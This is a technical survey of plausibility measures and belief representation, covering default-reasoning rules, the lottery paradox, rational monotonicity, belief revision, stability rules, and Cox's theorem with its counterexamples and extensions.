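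| Black balls in the urn | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| 50 | 5/8 | 5/6 |

Ann's value is higher under one distribution and Ben's is higher under the other, so the two are incomparable. Now let d be 1/10 under both distributions. Ann believes "black" to this degree whenever the ball is red or black, and Ben does whenever it is black or yellow. The two plausibilities in the comparability condition are therefore the two columns of the table. Pacuit and Yang's own counterexample has the same structure. (Aumann's theorem does not rule out this disagreement, because the values are not common knowledge. For all Ben knows, the ball is yellow, and then Ann gives black a probability of 0.)

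The version with multiplication applies to sets of distributions, since one can multiply functions separately for each distribution, but its conclusion covers only pairs of values whose difference exists. If Ann's value for some event is (0.50, 0.50) and Ben's is (0.45, 0.58), subtracting either from the other gives a negative number under one of the distributions, so their difference does not exist and the conclusion does not apply.

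There is a way around this for sets of distributions. If two people have a common belief to degree 0.9 under every distribution in the set, they also have it under each distribution separately. The original theorem then applies to each distribution, so their probabilities differ by at most 0.1 under each one, whether or not their values are comparable. If their values are common knowledge, those values are the same function. The general proof, which does not treat distributions separately, still fails when degrees of belief are only partially ordered.

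Pacuit and Yang report that their theorems cover several existing models, including conditional and lexicographic probabilities, which can rank events of probability 0. They say that the theorem typically fails or becomes trivial when the assumptions don't hold. They keep Aumann's assumption that everyone starts with the same degrees of belief. *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (Yang and Brandenburger, 2026) drops that assumption and several others, but still represents degrees of belief as numerical probabilities.

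### Is the definition too general?

Friedman and Halpern said that, given how little their definition requires, it is perhaps not surprising that every systematic approach they knew of fits it. As a theory of what it is reasonable to believe, the definition excludes very little, and decomposability doesn't exclude much more. The ranking of the 32 events on five states that no probability function matches is a plausibility measure. It is also decomposable, because it satisfies de Finetti's axioms of transitivity and additivity, which together imply decomposability. It has an addition-like operation and ranks every pair of events, but no set of distributions fits it, and someone who trades on it can be led into a sure loss. For beliefs to fit a set of distributions, they must satisfy generalized finite cancellation, which is a much stronger condition.

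Halpern (2001), in a survey also called *Plausibility Measures*, defends the definition as a way of studying the theories together instead of one at a time. On this view, it is useful because it shows which property of a theory is responsible for a result. Lower probability supports him, since its lack of decomposability explains both why it has no addition and why the methods for Bayesian networks don't apply to it directly. The mistaken arguments for associativity also came to light because Friedman and Halpern did not assume it.

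The results on networks support Halpern less. Others had already used networks with ranks, and Nic Wilson's work implied that networks also suit possibility measures. The new case was sets of probability distributions, but there one could apply the ordinary theory to each distribution separately. Halpern's definition of independence differs from this only when some of the distributions give an event probability 0. His conditions also may not be necessary, so they don't settle which conditions networks require.

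The best evidence for the approach is a result about rules with exceptions, such as "birds typically fly". Researchers had found it remarkable that several theories with very different motivations obey the same axioms for such rules. In *Plausibility Measures and Default Reasoning*, Friedman and Halpern identified the exact condition under which a plausibility measure obeys these axioms, and concluded that the agreement was "almost inevitable".

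## Default rules as comparisons of plausibility

A default rule, such as "birds typically fly", holds in general but allows exceptions. One penguin refutes "all birds fly" but not "birds typically fly". "All birds fly" also implies that all penguins fly, whereas "birds typically fly" is compatible with "penguins typically don't fly".

Friedman and Halpern read a default rule as a comparison between two events. Birds typically fly if "it is a bird and it flies" is more plausible than "it is a bird and it doesn't fly". Writing A → B for "if A, then typically B", their definition is:

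A → B holds exactly when Pl(A and B) > Pl(A and not B), or when Pl(A) = ⊥.

The last clause covers conditions that the person considers impossible, from which every default follows by convention. If the two events are incomparable, neither A → B nor A → not-B holds.

Ranks, which measure surprise, can represent penguins as an exception to the rule that birds fly. Let a flying bird that isn't a penguin have rank 0, any flightless bird rank 1, and a flying penguin rank 2. Then the least surprising birds fly, but the least surprising penguins don't.

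### The six rules

Sarit Kraus, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor published a set of rules in 1990 for deriving defaults from other defaults:

- Reflexivity: A → A. Birds are typically birds.
- Left equivalence: if A and A′ are logically equivalent, A → B gives A′ → B. If bachelors typically rent, so do unmarried men.
- Right weakening: if B implies C, A → B gives A → C. If birds typically fly, they typically fly or swim.
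- And: A → B and A → C give A → "B and C". If birds typically fly and typically build nests, they typically do both.
- Or: A → C and B → C give "A or B" → C. If sparrows typically fly and gulls typically fly, then anything that is a sparrow or a gull typically flies.
- Cautious monotonicity: A → B and A → C give "A and C" → B. If birds typically fly and typically build nests, then birds that build nests typically fly.

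Researchers disagree about which further conclusions defaults should support, but many accept these six rules as a minimum. The rules don't allow adding arbitrary conditions to a default, so "birds typically fly" doesn't yield "penguins typically fly". Cautious monotonicity allows adding only conditions that typically hold anyway.

### The lottery

If plausibility is probability, A → B means that B has probability above 1/2 given A. Suppose a lottery has three tickets, each with a 1/3 chance of winning. "Ticket 1 loses" and "ticket 2 loses" each have probability 2/3, so both hold by default. Both lose only if ticket 3 wins, which has probability 1/3, so the And rule fails. Cautious monotonicity also fails, because given that ticket 1 loses, ticket 2 loses with probability exactly 1/2.

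The Or rule can fail when the two conditions overlap. Suppose a club has seven members. Three are retired and play both tennis and golf. The other four are not retired, and two play only tennis and two only golf. Three of the five tennis players and three of the five golfers are retired, but only three of the seven people who play tennis or golf are.

A higher threshold doesn't help. If "typically" means a probability above 0.99, each ticket in a lottery with 101 tickets typically loses. Applying the And rule repeatedly then implies that every ticket loses, which is impossible.

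Sets of distributions have the same problem. Suppose a person knows that Ellsberg's urn holds between 20 and 40 black balls, and so between 20 and 40 yellow ones. Each colour then has a probability of at most 4/9 under every distribution. By the unanimity rule, a ball drawn from the urn is typically not red, typically not black and typically not yellow.

### A condition that restores the And rule

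Friedman and Halpern looked for the property that a plausibility measure needs if the And rule is to hold. They found the following condition on events A, B and C, no two of which can occur together:

If Pl(A or B) > Pl(C) and Pl(A or C) > Pl(B), then Pl(A) > Pl(B or C).

The condition implies that if A is more plausible than B and more plausible than C, it is also more plausible than "B or C". Combining alternatives that are each less plausible than A therefore never produces one that is more plausible than A. The lottery violates the condition, because "1 or 2" is more probable than 3, and "1 or 3" is more probable than 2, but 1 is not more probable than "2 or 3".

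To see that the condition gives the And rule, suppose that A → B and A → C, and that A is not impossible. Split A into three parts:

- X: A, B and C all hold.
- Y: A and B hold, but C doesn't.
- Z: A holds, but B doesn't.

1. Since A → B, "X or Y" ranks above Z.
2. Since A → C, "A and C" ranks above "A and not C". "X or Z" contains "A and C", and "A and not C" contains Y, so "X or Z" ranks above Y.
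3. By the condition, X ranks above "Y or Z". X is the part of A in which both B and C hold, and "Y or Z" is the rest of A, so A → "B and C".

The condition is also necessary. If it fails for some X, Y and Z, let A be "X, Y or Z". Then A → not-Z and A → not-Y both hold, but A → "neither Y nor Z" doesn't.

Cautious monotonicity needs no further condition, because X ranks above "Y or Z" and therefore above Y alone, which means that "A and B" → C. The Or rule needs one more condition for the case in which both premises have impossible antecedents. If two events have the value ⊥, their union must have it too. Lower probability violates this in the urn, where black and yellow each have the value ⊥ but their union does not. Friedman and Halpern call a measure qualitative if it meets both conditions.

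Possibility measures with numerical values are qualitative. If A were no more possible than "B or C", it would be no more possible than whichever of B and C is more possible, say B. Then "A or C" would also be no more possible than B, which contradicts the premise that "A or C" is more possible than B.

This argument requires one of B and C to be at least as possible as the other, so it can fail when degrees come from a lattice. In the earlier urn example, the degree of an event was the set of compositions under which it can happen. "Red or black" ranks above yellow, and "red or yellow" ranks above black, because black and yellow are each impossible under one kind of composition. But red doesn't rank above "black or yellow", because both can happen under every composition. So the ball is typically not black and typically not yellow, but it isn't typically red. Taking the join of degrees therefore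 guarantees the And rule if the degrees are totally ordered, but not in general.

Friedman and Halpern nevertheless use joins to build a qualitative measure from any partial order that ranks states by normality. They give each state its own degree and each event the join of its states' degrees, and they choose the degrees so that a state more normal than two others also ranks above the two together. Under this measure, at least when there are finitely many states, A → B holds if B is true in all the most normal states where A is true. Another approach, which goes back to the philosopher Ernest Adams, uses an infinite sequence of probability distributions and counts A → B as true if the probability of B given A approaches 1 along the sequence. This avoids the lottery problem because if the probabilities of two kinds of exception both approach 0, so does their sum.

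### When the rules are sound and complete

The six rules are sound for a class of plausibility measures if, whenever a set of defaults holds in one of the measures, every default the rules derive from that set also holds in that measure. Friedman and Halpern proved that the rules are sound for a class exactly when every measure in it is qualitative. Ranks, numerical possibility measures, orders of normality and Adams's sequences all meet this condition.

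The rules are complete for a class of measures if one can use them to derive every default that follows from a finite list of defaults. A default follows from a list if it holds in every measure in the class in which the whole list holds. Friedman and Halpern proved that the rules are complete for a class of qualitative measures exactly when the class is "rich". A class is rich if, for every list of mutually exclusive statements, some measure in the class ranks them in strictly descending order, with the last one at ⊥. All the classes just mentioned are rich, which explains why such different theories support the same conclusions.

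The theorem also shows how hard it is to go beyond the six rules. They don't yield "red birds typically fly" from "birds typically fly", because red birds are an exception in some qualitative measures. One could consider only measures in which colour is irrelevant to flight, but that class is not rich. One could also pick a single preferred measure that satisfies the listed defaults and accept whatever holds in it, as most work that goes beyond the rules does.

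### Giving up the And rule instead

Billington (2026), in *Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic*, draws the opposite conclusion from the three-ticket lottery. He considers it obvious that each ticket is likely to lose but that no two are likely to both lose. He concludes that a logic of plausible reasoning must not, in general, conjoin plausible conclusions, though it may conjoin a plausible conclusion with a fact.

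This is one of his 17 principles, 14 of which he considers necessary and three desirable. Another is that a logic must accept a statement exactly when the evidence for it sufficiently outweighs the evidence against it. His Plausible Logic uses no numbers and is first-order, so it can express claims about "every" and "some" individual. His main result is that it satisfies all 14 necessary principles and one of the desirable ones, and gives the right answers in all his test cases. It has eight procedures for drawing conclusions, because the same information can support different sensible conclusions.

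Neither the six rules nor Billington's reading can accommodate everything that seems true of the lottery. Under the six rules, the tickets can't all be typical losers, since it would follow that no ticket wins. If a person treats the tickets alike, none of them is a typical loser, even if there are a million. Billington can say that each ticket will probably lose, but his logic doesn't let anyone combine such conclusions automatically. His reading suits defaults about frequency, such as his example "most mammals have fur". The six rules suit assumptions that a person relies on together, such as that the corridor is clear and the car is where they left it.

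### Rational monotonicity

Cautious monotonicity lets a person add a condition that typically holds. A stronger rule, rational monotonicity, lets them add any condition that they haven't ruled out:

If A → B holds and A → not-C does not, then "A and C" → B.

If birds typically fly, and it is not the case that birds are typically not red, then red birds typically fly.

Friedman and Halpern proved that a qualitative measure obeys this rule exactly when it meets two more conditions for events A, B and C, no two of which can occur together:

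1. If A ranks below B, then A ranks below C or C ranks below B.
2. If A ranks below "B or C", then A ranks below B or below C.

Under the first condition, no event can be incomparable with both members of a ranked pair. A total order guarantees this condition but not the second. Suppose there are three states, a, b and c. Events containing both a and b have the value 1, and all other nonempty events have the value 1/2. This measure is qualitative and totally ordered, but it violates rational monotonicity. The state is typically not c, because "a or b" has the value 1 and c has 1/2. "A or c" isn't ruled out, because it ties with b. Rational monotonicity therefore requires that, given "a or c", the state is still typically not c, but this fails because a ties with c. Ranks and numerical possibility measures satisfy rational monotonicity because they are totally ordered and give a union the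 value of its most plausible part.

The first condition is the one that incomparability can break. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part I*, discuss a technician who tests a full adder, a circuit that adds three binary digits. It has five gates:

| Gate | Inputs | Output goes to |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | first and second digits | X2 and A2 |
| X2 | X1 and third digit | last digit of the sum |
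| A1 | first and second digits | O1 |
| A2 | X1 and third digit | O1 |
| O1 | A1 and A2 | carried digit |

The technician enters 1, 0 and 1. The sum is two, which is 10 in binary, so the last digit should be 0 and the carried digit 1. The circuit gives 1 and 0 instead. A fault in X1 alone would explain this, as would faults in both X2 and O1, or in both X2 and A2.

Suppose faults are rare and independent, and the technician doesn't know which gates fail more often. Then one set of faults is more plausible than another only if it is a proper subset of the other. None of the three explanations contains another, so the technician believes only that one of them is right. It follows that X1 and O1 are not both faulty, since no explanation includes both. The technician leaves open whether O1 is faulty, since only one of the explanations includes it.

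Now suppose the technician learns that O1 is faulty. The simplest explanations become "X1 and O1" and "X2 and O1", which are incomparable. The technician no longer believes that X1 and O1 are not both faulty, so rational monotonicity fails. The first condition fails because "X1 and O1" ranks below "X1 alone", but "X2 and O1" is incomparable with both.

If the technician instead ranks explanations by the number of faults, the order is total, and their only initial belief is that X1 alone is faulty. This belief rules out a fault in O1, so the rule doesn't apply.

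### Is losing the rule a fault?

The argument for rational monotonicity is that people should change their minds no more than new information requires. If a person hasn't ruled out C, learning C doesn't contradict anything they believe, so it shouldn't give them a reason to drop a belief. The standard theory of belief revision, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, includes this requirement.

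The technician's case suggests that the requirement is too strong. The technician believed that X1 and O1 weren't both faulty only because a fault in X1 made a second fault unnecessary. Once the technician knows that O1 is faulty, this reason is gone. Keeping the belief would mean concluding that X2 is faulty and X1 is sound, although the technician has no idea which of the two fails more often.

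The usual argument for partial orders is that a person may be unable to tell which of two events is more plausible. Friedman and Halpern reply that total orders can represent this if the person considers several of them possible, with one event more plausible in some and the other more plausible in others. Someone who meets an islander, for example, may not know whether he belongs to a tribe that usually tells the truth or one that usually lies. A person believes whatever is more plausible than its negation in every order they consider possible.

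But this doesn't prevent the failure, because each order can obey rational monotonicity while the beliefs on which the orders agree violate it. Suppose the technician considers two orders possible. In the first, X1 fails far more often than the other gates, so the best explanation is that X1 alone is faulty, and if O1 is faulty, the best explanation is that X1 and O1 both are. In the second, the best explanation is that X2 and O1 are faulty. Both orders support the belief that X1 and O1 are not both faulty, and the second leaves open that O1 is faulty. Given that O1 is faulty, however, the technician loses that belief, because the first order no longer supports it.

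The disagreement also matters less when deriving defaults from a list of defaults, because Lehmann and Magidor proved that restricting orders of normality to those that obey rational monotonicity adds no new conclusions. The rule requires a premise that some default does not hold, and a list of defaults never contains such a premise.

### Changing beliefs over time

Friedman and Halpern use the same comparisons to describe how beliefs change. A person starts with a plausibility measure over possible histories, each a complete course of events. With each observation, the person discards the histories it contradicts and keeps the order of the rest, much as a Bayesian conditions a prior probability. If the initial measure is qualitative, it stays qualitative, and the person's beliefs always obey the And rule.

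They proved that a person believes B after learning exactly A if and only if the default A → B held beforehand. The proof assumes that the person knows the time, forgets nothing and is certain of their own plausibility measure, and that the facts in question do not change.

In a second test of the circuit, the two ways of ranking faults lead to different changes of belief. The technician enters three zeros, and the carried digit is 1 instead of 0. A fault in X1 alone can't cause this. The possible two-fault explanations are now X1 with A1, A2 or O1, and X2 with A2 or O1.

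- The technician who counts faults believed that only X1 was faulty. The new result contradicts this, so they drop their only explanation and adopt all five.
- The technician who can't compare the gates keeps the two explanations that include X2 and replaces "X1 alone" with the three that add a fault to it.

Counting faults and using the partial order lead to the same five explanations. Friedman and Halpern proved that, in general, someone who counts faults considers new explanations only after a result that contradicts all the current ones. Someone who uses the partial order may have to consider new ones after any test, but each new one extends an explanation that the test has just eliminated.

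A person can also condition a plausibility measure on an event that they considered negligible. In Adams's sequences, the probability that a belief is false approaches 0, and one can't condition an ordinary probability function on an event of probability 0. A plausibility measure still ranks the histories in which the belief is false.

Friedman and Halpern's *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* shows that two established theories of belief change are special cases of conditioning, with different initial plausibility measures. Belief revision describes how to accept new information about a fixed set of facts, and belief update describes how to respond to a change in the world. For update, histories are more plausible the later their abnormal events occur, so the person always explains a surprise by a recent change. If every statement is given a date, as in "the block was on the table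 at time 0", update meets all the requirements of revision except that the initial measure be totally ordered. Several later versions of revision drop that requirement.

Both theories also assume that an observation carries no information beyond its content. Friedman and Halpern point out that this is often false. For example, a trekker in Nepal who sees what the weather is like in Boston has probably also learned that Nepal has cable television.

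### Deriving beliefs from probabilities

A rule can derive a person's plain beliefs, such as "the ball isn't blue", from their exact probabilities. After updating the probabilities, the person can apply the rule again to get new beliefs. Kevin Kelly and Hanti Lin proved that, under plausible assumptions about the rule, if a method of revising the beliefs directly always gives the same result, it can't obey both the Or rule and rational monotonicity.

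Lin and Kelly keep the Or rule. They rank one state above another if it is more than, say, twice as probable, and a person believes that the true state is one that no other state outranks. This order is partial even though the probabilities are exact. Suppose a ball is drawn from an urn that holds 5 red, 3 green and 2 blue balls. Red outranks blue, and no other pair is ranked, so the person believes that the ball isn't blue. If they then learn that it isn't red, they lose this belief, because green is only one and a half times as probable as blue. This violates rational monotonicity, because they hadn't ruled out green. Lin and Kelly proved that the six rules are sound and complete for beliefs of this kind.

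The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's stability rule keeps rational monotonicity instead. A proposition is stable if its probability stays above 1/2 when a person learns anything compatible with it, and the person believes the strongest stable proposition and everything that follows from it. With the same urn, "red or green" is stable, but "red" is not because its probability is exactly 1/2, so the person again believes that the ball isn't blue. After learning that it isn't red, they give green a probability of 3/5 and still believe that it isn't blue.

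But the stability rule violates the Or rule. Suppose the urn holds 4 red, 3 green and 3 blue balls. If the person learns that the ball is green, they believe that it isn't blue. If they learn that it isn't green, red has probability 4/7, so they believe that it is red and therefore not blue. Yet before learning either, they don't believe that it isn't blue, because "red or green" is not stable. Learning that the ball is green or blue would lower its probability to 1/2.

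In *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, Krzysztof Mierzewski characterises the belief changes that the stability rule produces. Suppose we know the strongest proposition a person would believe after learning each possible piece of evidence. His theorem gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a single probability function on finitely many states to produce all these beliefs by the stability rule. A proposition is stable exactly when each state in it is more probable than all the states outside it combined, so each belief amounts to a list of comparisons between events. The same probability function must satisfy all these comparisons, so the conditions include a variant of finite cancellation. Mierzewski also determines when a single probability function fits two separately given relations, "more plausible" and "at least as plausible", a question Konek had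 left open.

No ranking of states by plausibility can replace these conditions. Suppose three states have probabilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The person believes that one of the first two obtains, since each is more probable than the third. If they then learn for certain that one of the first two obtains, the probability of the first rises to about 0.53, and they now believe that it is the actual state. Learning something they already believed has changed their beliefs. This can't happen with a ranking of states, because the top states would be the same before and after.

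## Cox's theorem and the case for a total order

Every theory described so far lets a person leave some pairs of events unranked. Cox's theorem is often taken to show that this is a mistake. The physicist Richard Cox argued in a 1946 article that anyone who reasons consistently about degrees of belief must follow the rules of probability, and he developed the argument at book length in *The Algebra of Probable Inference* (1961). The argument requires only that two correct ways of calculating the same thing agree, and it involves no bets or choices.

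### From two axioms to the rules of probability

Write A | C for the plausibility of A given C. Cox takes it to be a number, but leaves the scale open. He compares this with the steepness of a staircase, which one can give as an angle or as the ratio of a step's height to its width. The stairs are equally steep either way. He then assumes two axioms:

1. The plausibility of "not A" given C depends only on the plausibility of A given C.
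2. The plausibility of "A and B" given C depends only on the plausibility of B given C and the plausibility of A given "B and C".

The logician John Venn doubted that a single set of principles could cover testimony, memory, long calculations and games of chance. Cox answered that the second axiom applies to all of them. A long bank statement is less likely to be right than a short one for the same reason that a long run of luck at dice is less likely than a short one. His most elaborate example is the medieval traveller Sir John Maundeville, who reported that one could still see Noah's Ark on Mount Ararat. The report is probable only if Maundeville probably wrote from memory and did not invent it, if his memory was probably sound given that he did, and if he or his informants probably saw the Ark given both.

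In symbols, there are two functions, F and S, such that

A and B | C = F(A | B and C, B | C)
not A | C = S(A | C)

The argument from here to the rules of probability has four steps.

1. One can calculate the plausibility of "A and B and C" given D in two ways. Let x be the plausibility of A given "B, C and D", y that of B given "C and D", and z that of C given D. Combining B with C first gives F(x, F(y, z)), and combining A with B first gives F(F(x, y), z). Both are the plausibility of the same proposition, so they must be equal.
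2. If this equation holds for all numbers on the scale, and F is smooth and increasing, a standard result shows that one can relabel the scale so that F becomes multiplication. Certainty then has the value 1.
3. Suppose that at least one of A and B must be true, and that their plausibilities on the new scale are x and y. "A and not B" is then just "not B", with plausibility S(y). Dividing by x gives the plausibility of "not B" given A, so B given A has plausibility S(S(y)/x). The plausibility of "A and B" is therefore x × S(S(y)/x). Starting from B gives y × S(S(x)/y), and the two must be equal.
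4. The smooth solutions of that equation have the form S(x) = (1 − xᵐ)^(1/m) for some positive number m. So xᵐ and S(x)ᵐ add up to 1. If we relabel the scale once more by replacing x with xᵐ, multiplication still works, and the values of A and "not A" add up to 1.

The second relabelling matters because someone can break the sum rule while holding the same beliefs as someone who obeys it. Suppose a person reports the square of each probability. In Ellsberg's urn, red then has the value 1/9 and "black or yellow" has 4/9, which add up to 5/9. Both axioms still hold, because the squares obey the product rule and the value of a proposition determines the value of its negation. Here m is 1/2, and taking square roots recovers 1/3 and 2/3.

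### Where comparability enters

Cox assumes a total order rather than deriving one. He represents plausibility as a real number before stating his first axiom, and any two real numbers can be compared. Checking which of the earlier theories satisfy his two axioms shows how much depends on this assumption.

Lower probabilities violate the first axiom. In the urn, black has lower probability 0 and its complement has 1/3, while the empty event also has lower probability 0 and its complement has 1. No function S can map 0 to both 1/3 and 1.

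Pairs of lower and upper probabilities satisfy the first axiom, since the complement of an event with the pair (l, u) has the pair (1 − u, 1 − l), but they fail the second. Suppose the urn holds at least one black and one yellow ball, and someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. The probability that the first ball is black lies between 1/90 and 59/90. Given a black first ball, the probability that the second is black has the same range, as does the probability that it is yellow. The axiom would therefore give "black, then black" and "black, then yellow" the same pair. But the upper probability of "black, then black" is about 0.43 and that of "black, then yellow" is about 0.11, because the more black balls the urn holds, the fewer yellow ones it holds.

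Functions that give an event's probability under each distribution in a set pass both tests, since one can subtract and multiply separately for each distribution. The whole first step of the argument holds for these functions, except when conditioning on an event that has probability 0 under some distribution. Only the premise that a degree of belief is a single number excludes a set of distributions.

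Cox justifies the premise briefly, observing that everyone gives "fuller assent" to some inferences than to others, and finding it natural to suppose that "under some conditions at least, probabilities are measurable". His observation shows that some pairs of inferences are ranked, but not that all are, as he concedes with his qualification. He had read Keynes's *Treatise* about thirty years earlier, and wrote that he had enjoyed nothing on the subject more since.

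The physicist Edwin Jaynes, who did much to spread Cox's theorem, wrote in *Probability Theory* (1995) that there is a uniquely determined set of rules for inference "if degrees of plausibility are represented by real numbers". The theorem therefore can't settle whether all degrees of belief are comparable, since someone who rejects universal comparability rejects that condition. Two section headings in Jaynes's appendix on other approaches, "Holdouts Against Universal Comparability" and "Speculations About Lattice Theories", suggest that he nonetheless thought the matter largely settled.

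*Foundations of Inference* (Knuth and Skilling, 2010) derives probability by "quantifying lattices of logical statements", and needs fewer assumptions than Cox because it relies on neither negation nor smoothness. Its lattice is the ordinary one, ordered by implication, and it assigns real numbers to the statements. Red and black are incomparable in that lattice because neither implies the other, but once each has a number, they are ranked or tied. The derivation concerns the rules that numbers must follow if one assigns them to statements, so it is no more an argument against lattice-valued belief than Cox's is.

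### A finite counterexample

The second step of Cox's argument has a gap that has nothing to do with comparability. It needs the equation F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z) for all x, y and z, but logic guarantees it only when some chain of propositions has exactly those plausibilities. If a person considers only finitely many events, most triples of numbers never occur in a chain. In 1999 Halpern used this to build a counterexample with twelve states in four groups of three. Each state has a weight, and a conditional probability is a ratio of weights:

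| Group | Weights | First state, given the first two | First two, given the group | First state, given the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | 3/19 |

In each row, the last column is the product of the two before it. We now lower the first state's plausibility given the whole of group 4 to slightly below 3/19 and raise the second state's by the same amount. The plausibilities given group 4 still add up to 1, so negation works as before. The groups differ enormously in total weight, so they do not interfere with one another.

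Let x, y and z be 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19. By the first row F(x, y) is 3/11, and by the third row F(3/11, z) is 3/19. By the second row F(y, z) is 5/19, and by the altered fourth row F(x, 5/19) is slightly less than 3/19. So F(F(x, y), z) and F(x, F(y, z)) differ. Multiplication would make them equal, and relabelling the scale can't remove the difference, so no relabelling turns these degrees of belief into probabilities. Yet the person never gets two different plausibilities for the same proposition, because no chain in the example has the plausibilities 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 in turn.

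One can rule out the example by assuming that plausibilities are dense, meaning that for any x, y and z there are chains whose values come as close to them as one likes. Halpern thought this assumption unreasonable. The LessWrong post *Book club update chapter 2 of probability theory* quotes his complaint that it disallows "notions of belief with only finitely many gradations", and adds that many AI projects consider only finitely many propositions. The post favors Kevin Van Horn's reply that the theory is meant to be universal, so its set of possible plausibilities should not have holes.

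A weaker assumption, which Arnborg and Sjödin (2015) call refinability in *What is the plausibility of probability?*, is enough. If some event already has a certain plausibility, one may add a new event with that plausibility as a subcase of any other possible event, without changing one's other beliefs. No new values are needed. In Halpern's example, one can take any possible event D and add a subcase C with plausibility 11/19, a subcase B of C with 5/11, and a subcase A of B with 3/5, because all three values are already in the table. The plausibility of "A and B and C" given D must then be both 3/19 and slightly less, which is a contradiction.

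Arnborg and Sjödin justify refinability by arguing that whatever process led a person to a plausibility in one place could lead to the same plausibility in another. If this makes a model inconsistent, they argue, the model was already defective. Refinability resembles Koopman's assumption that fair wheels with any number of sectors are conceivable, but it requires less, since a person whose beliefs have only ten gradations can satisfy it. Arnborg and Sjödin proved that Cox's conclusion follows given refinability, a total order and finitely many values.

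Halpern's example is therefore a weaker objection to Cox's theorem than it first seems. The person in the example can avoid contradiction only by never considering certain further events, which is an odd thing for rationality to depend on. But repairing the theorem restores only the step from numbers to probabilities, and still assumes that degrees of belief are numbers, or at least totally ordered.

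### A total order that isn't the real numbers

With infinitely many values, refinability and a total order aren't enough to give ordinary probability. Arnborg and Sjödin found a counterexample, and they widened the conclusion instead of adding an assumption to exclude it. Cox's premise that plausibility is a real number implies both that any two degrees can be compared and that no degree is infinitely smaller than another. Dropping the second claim gives what they call extended probability, which allows infinitesimals, numbers greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number.

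Their first theorem is that a totally ordered set of degrees fits inside an ordered field if its operations for "and" and for exclusive "or" obey the usual laws of multiplication and addition and always increase when one of their arguments does. An ordered field is a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply, divide and compare. The real numbers are one example. Another contains the real numbers and an infinitesimal ε, so that 1/3 + ε is greater than 1/3 but less than 1/3 plus any positive real number.

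Extended probabilities can express one of the comparisons that Koopman thought real numbers blur. The chance that a random dart hits the exact centre of a target can be an infinitesimal ε, which is greater than the 0 assigned to an impossible event. Arnborg and Sjödin consider several assumptions that theorists have used to derive real numbers from an ordering, such as Fine's assumption that enough copies of any non-zero probability add up to more than its complement. They regard these assumptions as different ways of ruling out infinitesimals and find none very compelling, except perhaps the assumption that plausibility is a real number if one uses it only to calculate expected utilities.

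### Hardy's scales

Cox's argument changes considerably if the values need only be partially ordered. Michael Hardy, a mathematician then at MIT, wanted to understand the argument and set out to restate it more abstractly. He ended with a different argument, whose assumptions he found more plausible than Cox's. According to Hardy (2002), in *Scaled Boolean Algebras*, degrees of belief should preserve two things that propositions already have, their order by implication and their complements. He calls a map ρ from events to a partially ordered set a scaling if

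1. whenever x implies y but not the reverse, ρ(x) < ρ(y);
2. whenever x and y both contain an event a and lie within an event b, ρ(x) < ρ(y) implies that the complement of x relative to a and b ranks above that of y, and a tie between x and y implies a tie between the complements.

The complement of x relative to a and b is a together with the part of b outside x. For example, if a is "red" and b is the whole urn, the relative complement of "red or black" is "red or yellow".

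Other theorists had assumed that if x ranks below y, and z is disjoint from both, then adding z to each preserves the order. Hardy derives this by taking complements twice.

1. Consider only what lies outside z. The rest of that region after removing x ranks above the rest after removing y.
2. Now take complements in the whole space, which reverses the order again. The complement of the first remainder is "x or z", and that of the second is "y or z", so "x or z" ranks below "y or z".

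The definition does not require every pair to be ranked. One of Hardy's examples ranks events by weak dominance across a set of probability measures. To show that the ranking is transitive, he requires the set to contain all averages of its members, but the ranking is transitive without this requirement. If the set contains a single measure, every pair is ranked. If it contains all measures, one event ranks below another only if the first implies the second. Hardy describes all scales as lying between the events themselves, ordered by implication, and totally ordered degrees.

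Hardy also requires every measure in his sets to give each possible event a probability above 0. His example is a shop that sells gadgets at $20, $21 and $23, for an average of $22. The proportions sold could be anything from 0, 1/2 and 1/2 to 1/3, 0 and 2/3. If one of the gadgets is in an unopened box, Hardy holds that neither extreme can be anyone's degrees of belief about it, because the first would make it certain that the box doesn't hold a $20 gadget. Someone who holds a set of distributions can agree and still include an extreme one in the set. A person whose set for the urn includes "no black balls" is not certain that the ball won't be black, because the other members of the set also count. Hardy's example applies to the urn, though, only if one knows that it holds both colours.

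Partially ordered degrees need not form a lattice, and Hardy gives an example. In it, a set A of whole numbers ranks below a set B if fewer numbers are in A but not B than in B but not A. The sets tie if these two counts are finite and equal. The even and odd numbers are incomparable because both counts are infinite. Removing 2 from the evens lowers their rank but leaves them incomparable with the odds, as the small-improvement test requires of a gap.

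A scaling preserves implication and complements, but this is not enough to give probabilities, whether or not the order is total. The ranking of events on five states that no probability function matches is a scaling, because it puts each event strictly above the events it contains and reverses under complements. Hardy gets from a complete ranking to a probability measure by adding a condition he calls divisibility.

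### Partially ordered degrees that fit in a ring

Arnborg and Sjödin start from stronger assumptions and reach a stronger conclusion. In 2003 they assumed that a partial order of degrees comes from a set of total orders by the unanimity rule, and admitted that they had no compelling argument for this. Arnborg offers one in a retrospect added in 2015. It builds on a 2012 thesis by Jörg Zimmermann, who showed that under slightly stronger assumptions partially ordered degrees fit inside a partially ordered ring, a system in which one can add, subtract and multiply by the usual laws, but not necessarily divide.

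1. No degree a above 0 gives 0 when multiplied by itself. If one did, refinability would allow two new events, each with plausibility a and each irrelevant to the other. Together they would have plausibility a × a = 0, and so be impossible. But the second event still has plausibility a once one has learned the first, so the two together are possible, which is a contradiction.
2. By standard results in algebra, a ring without such elements breaks up into fields. Each degree becomes a list with one entry from each field, and one adds and multiplies lists entry by entry.
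3. Each field can be totally ordered, so the entries in any one position of the lists form an extended probability distribution.

A partially ordered degree of belief is then a list of probabilities, and a state of belief is a set of probability distributions, which may include infinitesimal probabilities. For the urn, the list for black has one entry for each possible composition, and the entries range from 0 to 60/90.

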